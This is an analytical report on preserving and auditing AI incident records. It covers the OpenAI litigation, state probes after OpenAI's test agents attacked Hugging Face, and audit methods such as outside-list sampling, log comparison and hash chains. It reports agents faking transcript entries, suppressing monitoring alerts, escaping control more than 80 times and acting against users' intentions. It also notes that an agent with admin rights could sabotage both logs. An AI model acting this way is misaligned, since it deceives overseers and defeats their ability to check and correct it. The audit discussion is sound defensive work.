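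In their motion, the plaintiffs complain that OpenAI "deleted or compressed" conversations, but a compressed file still exists, so the dispute over compression is about the cost of access. They also say that OpenAI took no steps to comply with the May 2025 order, yet the agreement they signed that October refers to tables OpenAI had created in response to the order. OpenAI may still have failed to preserve everything the order covered, and Wang said in February 2026 that its compliance remained an issue.

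The plaintiffs want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample and to find that complete logs would have shown ChatGPT systematically reproducing their work. They also want the jury told about these findings. Under Rule 37(e), the court can presume what lost records contained only with proof that OpenAI intended to deprive the plaintiffs of the evidence. The plaintiffs also rely on a separate rule about disobeying court orders and on the court's inherent authority. The inherent authority argument may be weak for lost records. According to *Amended Rule 37(e)*, another commentary in Judicature, the official note to the 2015 rule says the rule displaces that authority.

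MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the plaintiffs wanted an "end run around proving their case". The company said it had spent hundreds of hours and millions of dollars providing evidence. According to Mealey's *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs' Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026), it argued that the motion relied on routine practices in hard-fought lawsuits and mischaracterized events. Robin Feldman, a law professor in San Francisco, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that a request for sanctions is itself unusual.

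OpenAI soon had a disclosure complaint of its own. It says the plaintiffs' lawyers did not reveal that they had funded a key study they cited. It also says that the court granted its motion on the subject in October and that the plaintiffs withdrew the study. The motion for sanctions still appears to be pending. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, reported on November 2 that the parties were also waiting for a ruling on whether the judge could decide the copyright claims without a trial.

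### The states' demands for incident records

In August 2026, the attorneys general of 15 states wrote to OpenAI asking it to preserve its incident records. A letter like this makes legal action easier to foresee, even though it is not a court order. OpenAI would therefore find it hard to argue later that it had no reason to stop deleting the records.

The transcripts of the Hugging Face attack were apparently safe for now. OpenAI could still supply some from July 7 when METR and Redwood visited on August 15, 39 days later, so it must have had a retention period longer than 30 days for them or have stopped deleting them. But the states might also need staff messages, security alerts and notes of decisions, which may have shorter retention periods. A useful preservation letter would list these separately and ask when each is due to be deleted.

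California later issued a subpoena, a legally enforceable demand for information, to OpenAI. Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks* reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta wants to determine whether OpenAI is legally responsible for its models' actions. The subpoena does not mean investigators have found a violation. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a court to stop OpenAI from continuing work on its most advanced models without outside oversight, among other requirements.

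Privacy is a weaker objection to these demands than to the newspapers' requests. The Hugging Face attack came from agents in an internal test, so preserving their transcripts does not break a promise to ChatGPT users. Where the agents copied other people's data, OpenAI could restrict access to those parts of the transcripts without deleting the rest.

### Ways to reduce the cost to privacy

A short hold is usually the best first step, because no later safeguard can bring back a deleted log. In the example of the ten-day incident, if a hold began on day 25, even the oldest logs would be only six days past their deletion date when the two sides agreed on terms. The hold could cover one agent and the relevant dates, and expire unless the requester justified renewing it. The May 2025 order had no end date and covered almost everything, so OpenAI could plausibly object on behalf of all its users.

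A random sample of logs can show how often something happens. Suppose a company has 20 billion conversations and gives an investigator a random 20 million, or one in 1,000. If ChatGPT reproduces articles in one conversation out of 10,000, the investigator should find about 2,000 examples. But if only 100 conversations in total reveal a dangerous fault, the sample has less than a 10% chance of including one. Someone investigating a particular incident therefore needs all the logs from the relevant period.

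De-identification lets experts study conversations without learning whose they are, but it can also remove evidence. A tool that deletes every name might remove a journalist's byline, which a newspaper could use to recognize its own article. Someone investigating fraud may need to know that 40 conversations came from one account. Replacing the account name with a consistent code would preserve that link, although a determined reader might still identify the account holder from the text of the conversations.

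Sealed custody means storing the complete records where nobody can read them until a court or an agreed procedure allows it. Wang's requirement that OpenAI separate the conversations it preserved was a step toward this. Sealed custody protects evidence of rare events better than sampling does, but it also keeps conversations that users asked the company to delete. If the developer is under investigation, an outside custodian would be more trustworthy, though moving the records creates another place they could be stolen from. The case for sealed custody is therefore stronger for records that cover a few days and a particular incident than for everything that hundreds of millions of people have typed.

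## Whether anyone can check that records are complete

Sealed custody protects the logs a developer puts into it, but the custodian can't tell whether the developer withheld some or never created them. A duty to disclose such gaps is much more useful if someone can detect false statements about them. Otherwise, a developer that admits losing 5,000 transcripts will look worse than one that hides the same loss.

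### Sampling from an outside list

An auditor can't find missing transcripts by reading or randomly sampling the 45,000 that the developer supplied. The auditor has to sample from a separate record of what was run, such as the bills for computing time, and ask for the transcript of each sampled run.

Suppose the bills show all 50,000 runs and the auditor picks 100 at random. Since 10% of the transcripts are missing, the auditor should find about ten gaps. The chance of finding none is about one in 38,000, so even this small sample would almost certainly expose a false claim that the set was complete.

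If the auditor finds all 100 sampled transcripts, the 95% upper bound on the share of transcripts missing is about 3%. For a sample of n items with none missing, the bound is about 3/n. If 3% of the transcripts were missing, each draw would have a 97% chance of success, so the chance of finding all 100 would be 0.97^100, or a little under 5%. If more were missing, that chance would be even lower.

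A 3% bound would allow for up to 1,500 missing runs out of 50,000. That might not matter for an estimated error rate, but it would rule out any claim that the agent never did something. Lowering the bound to 0.1% would take a sample of 3,000 runs with none missing, and up to 50 of the 50,000 could still be missing.

METR used the message board as its outside list and tried to trace 100 random messages back to the Hugging Face transcripts. AI analysts found the exact action behind 93 messages, only the likely author of six more, and no author for the last one. The 3/n rule does not apply directly because seven messages were not fully traced.

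In the sample of 100 messages, one came from an agent missing from the set. This gives a 95% upper bound of about 4.7% on the missing share, which fits METR's view that the agents in the set produced well over 95% of the board's activity. Seven of the 100 messages were missing from the transcripts, which raises the upper bound to about 13%. METR's estimate that the transcripts contain a bit over 90% of the activity is therefore reasonable, but the sample alone does not rule out 88%.

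Two of the six partly traced messages came from a single agent, whose transcript is missing that period because of a system reset. In its later reasoning, the agent mentioned seeing messages that it had written but did not remember sending. The board still had evidence of what the agent did during that period.

The test could find only certain kinds of gap. METR sampled individual messages from the main board and left out shared files. An agent that read the board but never posted could not appear in the sample, and one that posted twice was far less likely to appear than one that posted 500 times. The result therefore measures the share of messages covered, which may differ from the share of agents covered. The test also could not detect messages that an agent deleted before OpenAI copied the board.

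A weak tracing search can make records look less complete than they are. In the earlier test of 15 messages, METR found three authors and OpenAI found six in the same transcripts. Wrong matches would have the opposite effect. METR told its AI analysts to try creative methods if they found no match at first, which might lead them to accept a wrong one. Checking a few dozen matches by hand would show how often this happens.

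### Comparing two independent records

When no complete list of records exists, an auditor can still compare two incomplete ones. Ecologists estimate fish populations this way. They catch some fish, mark and release them, then check what share of a second catch is marked.

Suppose log A, which the agent's own software writes, holds 900 events. Log B, from a network monitor that records only some of the traffic, holds 500. The auditor finds 450 events in both. Log A therefore caught 450 of the 500 events in log B, or 90%. If it caught the same share of all events, the total is:

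900 × 500 / 450 = 1,000

The two logs hold 950 different events between them, so the estimate implies that another 50 appear in neither.

This method works only if the logs fail independently. Suppose a power failure stopped both logs for an hour while another 250 events happened. The auditor would still count 900 events in log A, 500 in log B and 450 in both, and would still estimate a total of 1,000. The true total would be 1,250, so log A would cover 72% of events instead of 90%. Shared faults like this make records look more complete than they are. Such faults are more likely when one company runs both logs on the same computers, and an agent with administrator rights over both logs could cause one deliberately.

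Poor matching has the opposite effect. If the two logs name events differently and the auditor misses 45 of the 450 matches, the estimated total rises to 1,111 and log A's apparent coverage falls to 81%. The auditor would then accuse the developer of losing records of events that never happened.

To avoid this, *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) recommends giving each external action an identifier and checking the agent's log and an independent record against each other. In its invented example, a firm claims that a person approves every email its agent sends outside the company. The agent keeps a log, a server records approvals, and a mail gateway records deliveries. If the gateway delivered an email that is missing from the agent's log, the log is incomplete. If the log includes an email that the gateway never delivered, the entry may be false. The second comparison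 could help expose faked entries like those in the Hugging Face transcripts, because a command that never ran should have left no trace in other records.

In the example, the agent emails a document to a press address. Its log shows that a user clicked to confirm, but the approval server has no matching approval. If the server's log is complete for the relevant period, that one email disproves the firm's claim, even if other records are missing. To prove the claim, the firm would have to account for every email. A storage migration destroyed the server's log for the hour when another email was sent, so Zhao and colleagues treat the result for that email as undecidable. Auditors of AI developers could usefully adopt "undecidable" as a third verdict, so that a missing record doesn't count in the developer's favor.

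The best second record to compare against is usually one kept by another organization. For instance, Hugging Face reported cutting off the agents' access on July 13, the same end date OpenAI had chosen for the investigation. But comparing records can't reveal an action that no log recorded.

### Chained hashes

A different technique shows whether anyone has changed a log since the computer wrote it. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a piece of data, and changing even one letter of the data produces a different hash. In a chained log, the computer calculates each entry's hash from the entry and the previous entry's hash:

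1. The first entry is "Agent starts." The computer calculates hash 1 from it.
2. The second is "Agent opens password file." The computer calculates hash 2 from this entry and hash 1.
3. The third is "Agent stops." The computer calculates hash 3 from this entry and hash 2.

If someone deletes the second entry, hash 3 no longer matches the entries before it, and anyone who recalculates the chain will find the mismatch. The system in *aiAuthZ* (2026) also numbers the entries, so its checker can distinguish a missing entry from an altered one.

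A hash chain is weak against whoever controls the log, because they can recalculate it. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a biosecurity screening system for AI agents, acknowledges that someone with full control could rewrite the log from any point and produce a new set of valid hashes. They could also cut off the end, because the first 800 entries of a 1,000-entry chain still form a valid chain.

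The remedy is to give an outsider the latest hash and the number of entries before any dispute begins. A developer could send both to a regulator every night. They would fit on one line and reveal nothing about the log's contents. If someone later altered or removed one of those entries, the chain would no longer produce the regulator's hash. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) proposes storing hashes on a blockchain, a ledger shared among many computers, for the same reason. If only the operator keeps the log, outsiders still have to trust the operator.

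Chained hashes could have helped the Hugging Face investigators, who could not rule out that agents had edited the message board before OpenAI copied it. If the server had kept a chained log of messages and OpenAI had stored the log's latest hash elsewhere on July 12, METR could have checked whether anyone had changed the earlier messages. But chained hashes only reveal changes made after an entry is recorded, so they would not have exposed the faked transcript entries, which were false from the start.

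A hash chain also cannot reveal an event that nobody logged. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which presents another such system, calls completeness "an explicit non-goal" because the recorder can protect only the events that reach it. Some events are lost before they reach a recorder, even when nobody is hiding anything. *Hearsay* (2026) examined 395 records written by the software that runs AI agents and found 33 that could mislead a reader. Most of the 33 lacked some of the model's tool calls, which are its requests to run a command or use another program. If someone had chained those records afterwards, every hash would have been valid despite the missing calls.

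Chaining partly resolves the conflict between privacy and evidence. The system in *aiAuthZ* erases an entry's content when the retention period ends, but keeps its hash and records the erasure in the chain. The auditor can't recover the content but can see that the entry existed. If a chatbot company did this with conversations its users deleted, an investigator could at least count them.

### Tying logs to finished work

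An agent's finished work can also serve as the outside list. Kainan and Hershman (2026), in *Agentic process evidence*, a proposal from the software company JFrog, suggest attaching the logs of coding agents to the code they produce:

1. Software that the agent can't tamper with records each session in which an agent works on the code.
2. When someone saves the finished change, known as a commit, the software signs a statement that identifies the commit and lists the hash of each session's log.
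3. Before the company releases the code, an automatic check confirms the signature and hashes. It blocks the release if the statement is missing or a log does not match.

An auditor could then choose 100 commits at random and ask for the logs behind each one. If the developer had deleted a log, the signed statement would still list it, so the auditor would know to ask about it. For a customer-service agent, the auditor could use support case numbers instead of commits.

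The main risk is that the recording software misses a session. If three sessions shaped a change and the software recorded only two, the signed statement would list two and look complete. Kainan and Hershman acknowledge that a valid signature does not show that the statement includes every relevant fact. They report no results from using the system.

The method is weakest when an agent misbehaves without producing anything. An agent that reads a password file but changes no code leaves no commit for the auditor to pick. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a test, so a system built around commits would not have covered most of their activity.

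### Four levels of assurance

How much an auditor needs to check depends on how far it trusts the developer. Brundage and colleagues make this trust explicit in their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The last column gives their January 2026 estimates of when each level could be ready.

| Level | What the auditor does | What it assumes about honesty | What it could still miss | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
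| AAL-1, limited | Examines one system, typically for a few weeks | The company's statements are largely true. | Any intentional concealment | Already possible |
| AAL-2, moderate | Spends months on direct evidence, including samples of logs and interviews with staff | The company is not actively deceiving the auditor, and the sampled areas are representative. | Long-running concealment and undisclosed training runs | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
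| AAL-3, high | Monitors the company continuously for years and can examine anything | The company may conceal things, but the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent. | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Verifies hardware and records continuously, with several independent teams and surprise inspections | The company may be trying hard to deceive the auditor. | Completely new methods of evasion | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

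Audits at the first two levels are better at catching mistakes than fraud. An AAL-2 auditor can discover that a developer chose only its favorable test results, or that staff ignored a written policy, but only in the areas the auditor examines. A developer that left one server off the list from which the auditor drew its sample might still pass.

Brundage and colleagues think AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet technically or organizationally feasible, and their dates for reaching these levels assume that significant investment begins soon. Both levels need reliable compute accounting, which means tracking how a company uses its computing power. Comparing this record with the company's own account could reveal a large training run the company never mentioned. It would help much less in finding one missing transcript, since a single agent's run may use too little computing power to stand out. AAL-4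 also calls for destroying samples of hardware to look for tampering, and paying whistleblowers who report unexplained computing power.

Cost is another obstacle. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit could cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the top two levels several million dollars a year. The lower estimates may be too low for audits that involve reading many transcripts. METR used about $400,000 in free computing credits in six days, excluding salaries.

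### What can be checked now

Auditors can already verify several important disclosures if the developer gives them enough access. The rest depend on attestation.

| Disclosure | How to check it now | What still depends on the developer's word |
|---|---|---|
| How it selected the records | Rerun the search on the full store | That no other store exists |
| How much is missing | Sample from an outside list, or compare two independent logs | That nothing bypassed every log |
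| Whether anyone altered the records | Compare them with a hash that an outsider already holds | That the entries were true when made, and that nobody changed them before the outsider received the hash |
| When deletion is due | Inspect the deletion settings and look for the oldest surviving logs | That nobody will delete logs by hand |
| What it redacted | Let a court or trusted auditor compare the original with the redacted copy | That the original is itself complete |
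| Which faults its staff know about | Interview engineers and read incident files | That nobody knows of any others |

Whether auditors can check a fact or must take the company's word for it can depend on their access. The search that selected the final Hugging Face transcripts was simple enough for an outsider to repeat, but METR could not search OpenAI's systems directly and had to trust that the company had run the search properly. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw unfavorable conclusions when a company refuses access without adequate justification. That would discourage developers from offering a signed statement about something an auditor could have checked.

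When nobody can check a fact directly, a false attestation needs to carry a penalty, and the penalty must be larger the less likely the lie is to be exposed. Suppose a developer would gain $5 million by hiding a gap, and one in ten such lies is eventually exposed. A company that cared only about money would still expect to profit from lying unless the penalty exceeded $50 million. A penalty like California's $1 million maximum would be far too small, while the EU's maximum of €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion would be more than enough. If better checks exposed half of these lies, a penalty of just over $10 million would be enough.

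## Whether a stronger duty would make developers share or record less

A developer facing heavy penalties for hiding gaps in its records can protect itself without being more candid, by letting fewer outsiders see the records or by keeping fewer of them. Opponents of a strong duty to volunteer information argue that developers will learn that candor leads to lawsuits and bad press, and that the public will end up knowing less than under a weaker duty.

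The fear of deterring developers already influenced the drafting and redaction of the report on the Hugging Face attack, because METR was conscious that it "might incentivize AI developers not to bring external researchers in" after future incidents. Readers can't tell which passages METR would otherwise have written more bluntly, so this fear makes the report harder to interpret even though access was voluntary.

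### What OpenAI's disclosures cost it

OpenAI announced on July 21 that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. One of the 15 states that wrote to the company in August also issued a subpoena, according to the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (August 24, 2026).

California sued OpenAI on November 16, relying partly on the company's own disclosures. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites OpenAI's admission to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It also cites OpenAI's October report that agents had suppressed monitoring alerts, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). A lawyer at a rival company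 might conclude that not counting such incidents is safer.

But the complaint also criticizes OpenAI for disclosing too little, alleging that it answered subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", some blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. No court has ruled on these allegations. In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI replied that it had made an extensive and transparent effort to understand the problem, and that the suit singled it out for a challenge every major AI lab had identified.

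The attack probably caused much of the legal trouble. The Decoder reported that Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realized its own models were responsible, so OpenAI could not have kept the attack quiet. Alabama issued its subpoena two days before OpenAI and METR published their reports. The 80 losses of control are better evidence for the deterrence argument. According to the attorney general, as reported by Inc. Russia, OpenAI had notified dozens of organizations that its agents had got into their systems, and most of these cases had not been public.

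So far, the lawsuits have not visibly reduced sharing. Anthropic agreed in October to give METR "employee-like access", except to a few categories of information such as its model designs. OpenAI announced its agreements with four outside assessors on the day California sued. This is weak evidence, because both companies were under intense public pressure and might have offered more if they had worried less about lawsuits.

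### Fewer invitations

The concern that developers will share less applies only where access is voluntary, as METR's was. Even then, fewer assessments could be better than more. Suppose developers invite ten evaluators a year, every set of records has a serious gap, and only four evaluators discover the gap in theirs. The public gets four reports it can rely on and six that may mislead it. If a strict duty cut the invitations to six but every developer obeyed it, the public would get six reliable reports and no misleading ones. If the invitations fell to two, the public would probably be worse off.

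Developers that stopped inviting evaluators would likely be those with the most to hide, so the remaining reports would make the industry look safer than it is. If governments required audits of the AI they buy, as Brundage and colleagues propose, developers that refused would lose those sales.

### Fewer records

A law can more directly prevent developers from recording less by setting a minimum for what they must log and how long they must keep it. The EU AI Act, for example, requires logs from high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months, though this rule may not cover a developer's internal tests of a general-purpose model.

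Developers also have their own reasons to keep logs. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* that OpenAI claimed its new monitors flagged the Hugging Face attack more than 30 hours ahead in a replay. OpenAI would have struggled to run that test if it had deleted the transcripts.

A legal minimum is less useful for records of what people knew. Twenty House Democrats wrote to OpenAI on October 29 about two employees who had reportedly warned executives months before the attack that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing. According to the letter, which cites The New York Times, the executives replied that the tests had to move fast to ship the models on time. The lawmakers complained that OpenAI's August 31 reply to an earlier letter did not mention the warnings. A law can require software to log every command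 an agent runs, but managers who fear lawsuits can have conversations like this one in person and write nothing down.

### How aviation and medicine protect candor

Other industries have tried to get honest accounts of accidents without letting companies choose what to record, mostly by restricting how others can use certain records.

Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the international standard for investigating air accidents, the sole objective of an investigation is to prevent accidents, not to apportion blame or liability. The annex restricts the use of cockpit recordings and witness statements for other purposes unless a competent authority decides that the benefit outweighs the likely harm to current and future investigations.

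In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) can subpoena records and inspect wreckage, so it doesn't depend on an airline's goodwill. Federal law bars the board's accident reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, although its investigators' factual reports can be admissible. The board can't release cockpit voice recordings to the public, but it publishes the relevant parts of the transcript. A court can let the parties to a lawsuit hear a recording under strict conditions if they need it for a fair trial.

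These limits apply alongside a duty to record, since airliners must carry voice recorders even if pilots object. The rule also has to require recorders to keep enough sound. When a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines jet in January 2024, the recorder kept only two hours of sound, and it recorded over the accident because nobody stopped it in time. Congress passed a law that year requiring 25-hour recorders.

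An AI version of the NTSB could demand every transcript of an attack and publish its findings, but people suing the developer would have to prove their case from other evidence. The American rule might not have stopped California's suit, because it covers claims for damages and California mainly seeks penalties and a court order.

NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began in 1976, protects individuals who report mistakes and near misses. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others send their reports to NASA, which removes their names before sharing them. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) pays for the system but does not run it, because pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licenses. If a pilot breaks a rule inadvertently and reports it within ten days, the FAA generally waives the penalty. The waiver does not cover crimes, accidents or pilots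 with a recent violation.

The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 applies a similar idea to American hospitals. A hospital can send its analysis of an error to a patient safety organization, and the law generally keeps that analysis out of lawsuits. The patient's original medical record gets no such protection.

This distinction would suit AI developers well. Courts and regulators could still obtain an agent's transcript, but an engineer could write a frank memo about why the monitor missed the agent's behavior without worrying that a plaintiff's lawyer would use it in court. The risk is that a company would route every embarrassing document through the protected channel. Hospitals and patients have litigated which documents are protected. A memo stating that 5,000 transcripts are missing should not be protected, because the gap is a fact about the original records.

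### Whether protection works

The most striking evidence comes from Denmark, which in 2001 began requiring air traffic controllers to report safety incidents and protecting those who did. Reports were confidential, and controllers who filed them on time were generally safe from punishment, but they could be fined for failing to report. Naviair, the company that employs the controllers, said reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. Incidents are very unlikely to have risen sixtyfold, so most of the increase must have come from incidents that controllers would previously not have reported. Because the duty and the protection began together, this simple before-and-after comparison can't show how much each contributed, but it does show that requiring reports need not reduce them.

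People stay silent out of fear, but also because they do not realize that an event should be reported. In 2012 the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services compared harms found in a sample of Medicare patients' medical records with the hospitals' own incident reports. The hospitals' systems had captured only about 14% of the harms. For roughly 60% of all the harms, administrators said that staff had not seen the event as something to report. The patients left hospital in October 2008, before the 2005 Act's protections were fully in operation, so the study does not test those protections. It suggests that a clear list of what to report may matter as much as protection, which supports giving AI developers a list of material facts.

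Evidence is mixed on whether candor leads to lawsuits. Allen Kachalia and colleagues (2010) studied the University of Michigan's hospitals, which had begun to tell patients about errors and offer compensation. New claims fell from about 7 to 4.5 a month per 100,000 patient visits, and lawsuits fell from 2.1 to 0.75. The researchers cautioned that malpractice claims may have been falling across Michigan anyway.

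Benjamin McMichael and colleagues (2019) studied state laws that stop patients from using a doctor's apology as evidence. They found that the laws did not reduce lawsuits against surgeons and made other doctors more likely to be sued. One explanation is that an apology can reveal a mistake the patient would never have noticed. OpenAI's admission of 80 losses of control creates the same problem, because even if a law had kept the admission out of court, California would have learned that there were incidents to investigate.

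Airlines and hospitals are also poor comparisons for AI developers in some ways. Thousands of pilots make similar mistakes, so NASA can hide who sent a report by removing the names. But only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI systems. If a report said that hundreds of agents at a large developer had attacked a company that hosts models, readers would know which developer it was even without its name. Pooling smaller incidents from several developers is more practical. METR's Frontier Risk Report, for example, documented 44 cases in which agents at major developers had acted against their users' intentions.

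Leniency from the FAA is also valuable to pilots because the FAA controls their licenses. AI engineers don't have a license to lose and are more likely to fear being fired, so a regulator's promise of leniency would do little for them unless the law also limited their employer's power to fire them.

### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, on October 1, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. Korbak had been METR's contact during the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's own investigation.

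The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal report, which Hindustan Times carried as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. On September 1, The Information published details of a technique that reportedly made OpenAI's Astra model more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. While investigating the suspected leak, OpenAI's security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of the researchers had used disappearing messages on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, to talk to Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three outside investigators of the attack. Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to The Information, and the researchers deny sharing any with outsiders.

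OpenAI says the three fired researchers broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI told NPR they had done so more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. In a statement reproduced by Financial Express, OpenAI described a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers had acknowledged, and said it had never fired anyone for raising concerns. It told the Journal that staff were not allowed to use Signal for this purpose, but that this was not the only reason it fired the three.

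The researchers say they never received a written explanation. Korbak says OpenAI told him verbally that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, and replied publicly that "talking to METR was my job". The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reports that he believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni says he had permission to speak to Greenblatt and removed company secrets from what he shared. Wang says OpenAI cited her access to an executive's email. She says the company gave her that access for recruiting and did not remove it when she asked, and that she opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. OpenAI told the Journal that the access itself was not the problem.

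Outsiders can't tell which account is right, because OpenAI has not published the details of the alleged violations. But whether the remaining staff tell an evaluator about missing logs depends more on why they think OpenAI fired these three than on the actual reason. Korbak said former colleagues had told him they were now afraid to talk to third parties. Wang worried that employees would be "too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. Both have an interest in the dispute, and nobody has published a survey of OpenAI's staff. OpenAI says many of its researchers work productively with outside safety groups. Still, an engineer who had read both accounts might well hesitate to tell an evaluator about a gap in the logs without a manager's approval.

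Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that the researchers also feared OpenAI would use the firings to justify giving auditors "much more limited access and scope". OpenAI's November agreements show that it continued to work with METR, but they limit which employees the assessors can approach.

The disappearing messages also raise a problem for the researchers' side, because any that discussed the investigation were themselves safety records. Korbak had talked to Greenblatt on Signal as well as on OpenAI's Slack. If an engineer had mentioned a gap in the transcripts on Signal, neither OpenAI nor METR could later have shown who knew about it, or when. Disappearing messages do protect secrets from thieves, and Korbak called them a "basic security best practice".

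Korbak wants companies to set clear rules for how staff can talk to auditors. The House Democrats asked OpenAI to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. A useful rule would name the evaluators, list the facts about records that any employee may share with them, such as missing logs and deletion dates, and bar the company from punishing anyone who shares them in good faith. The evaluators should keep the messages, since staff would probably say less if their managers could read them.
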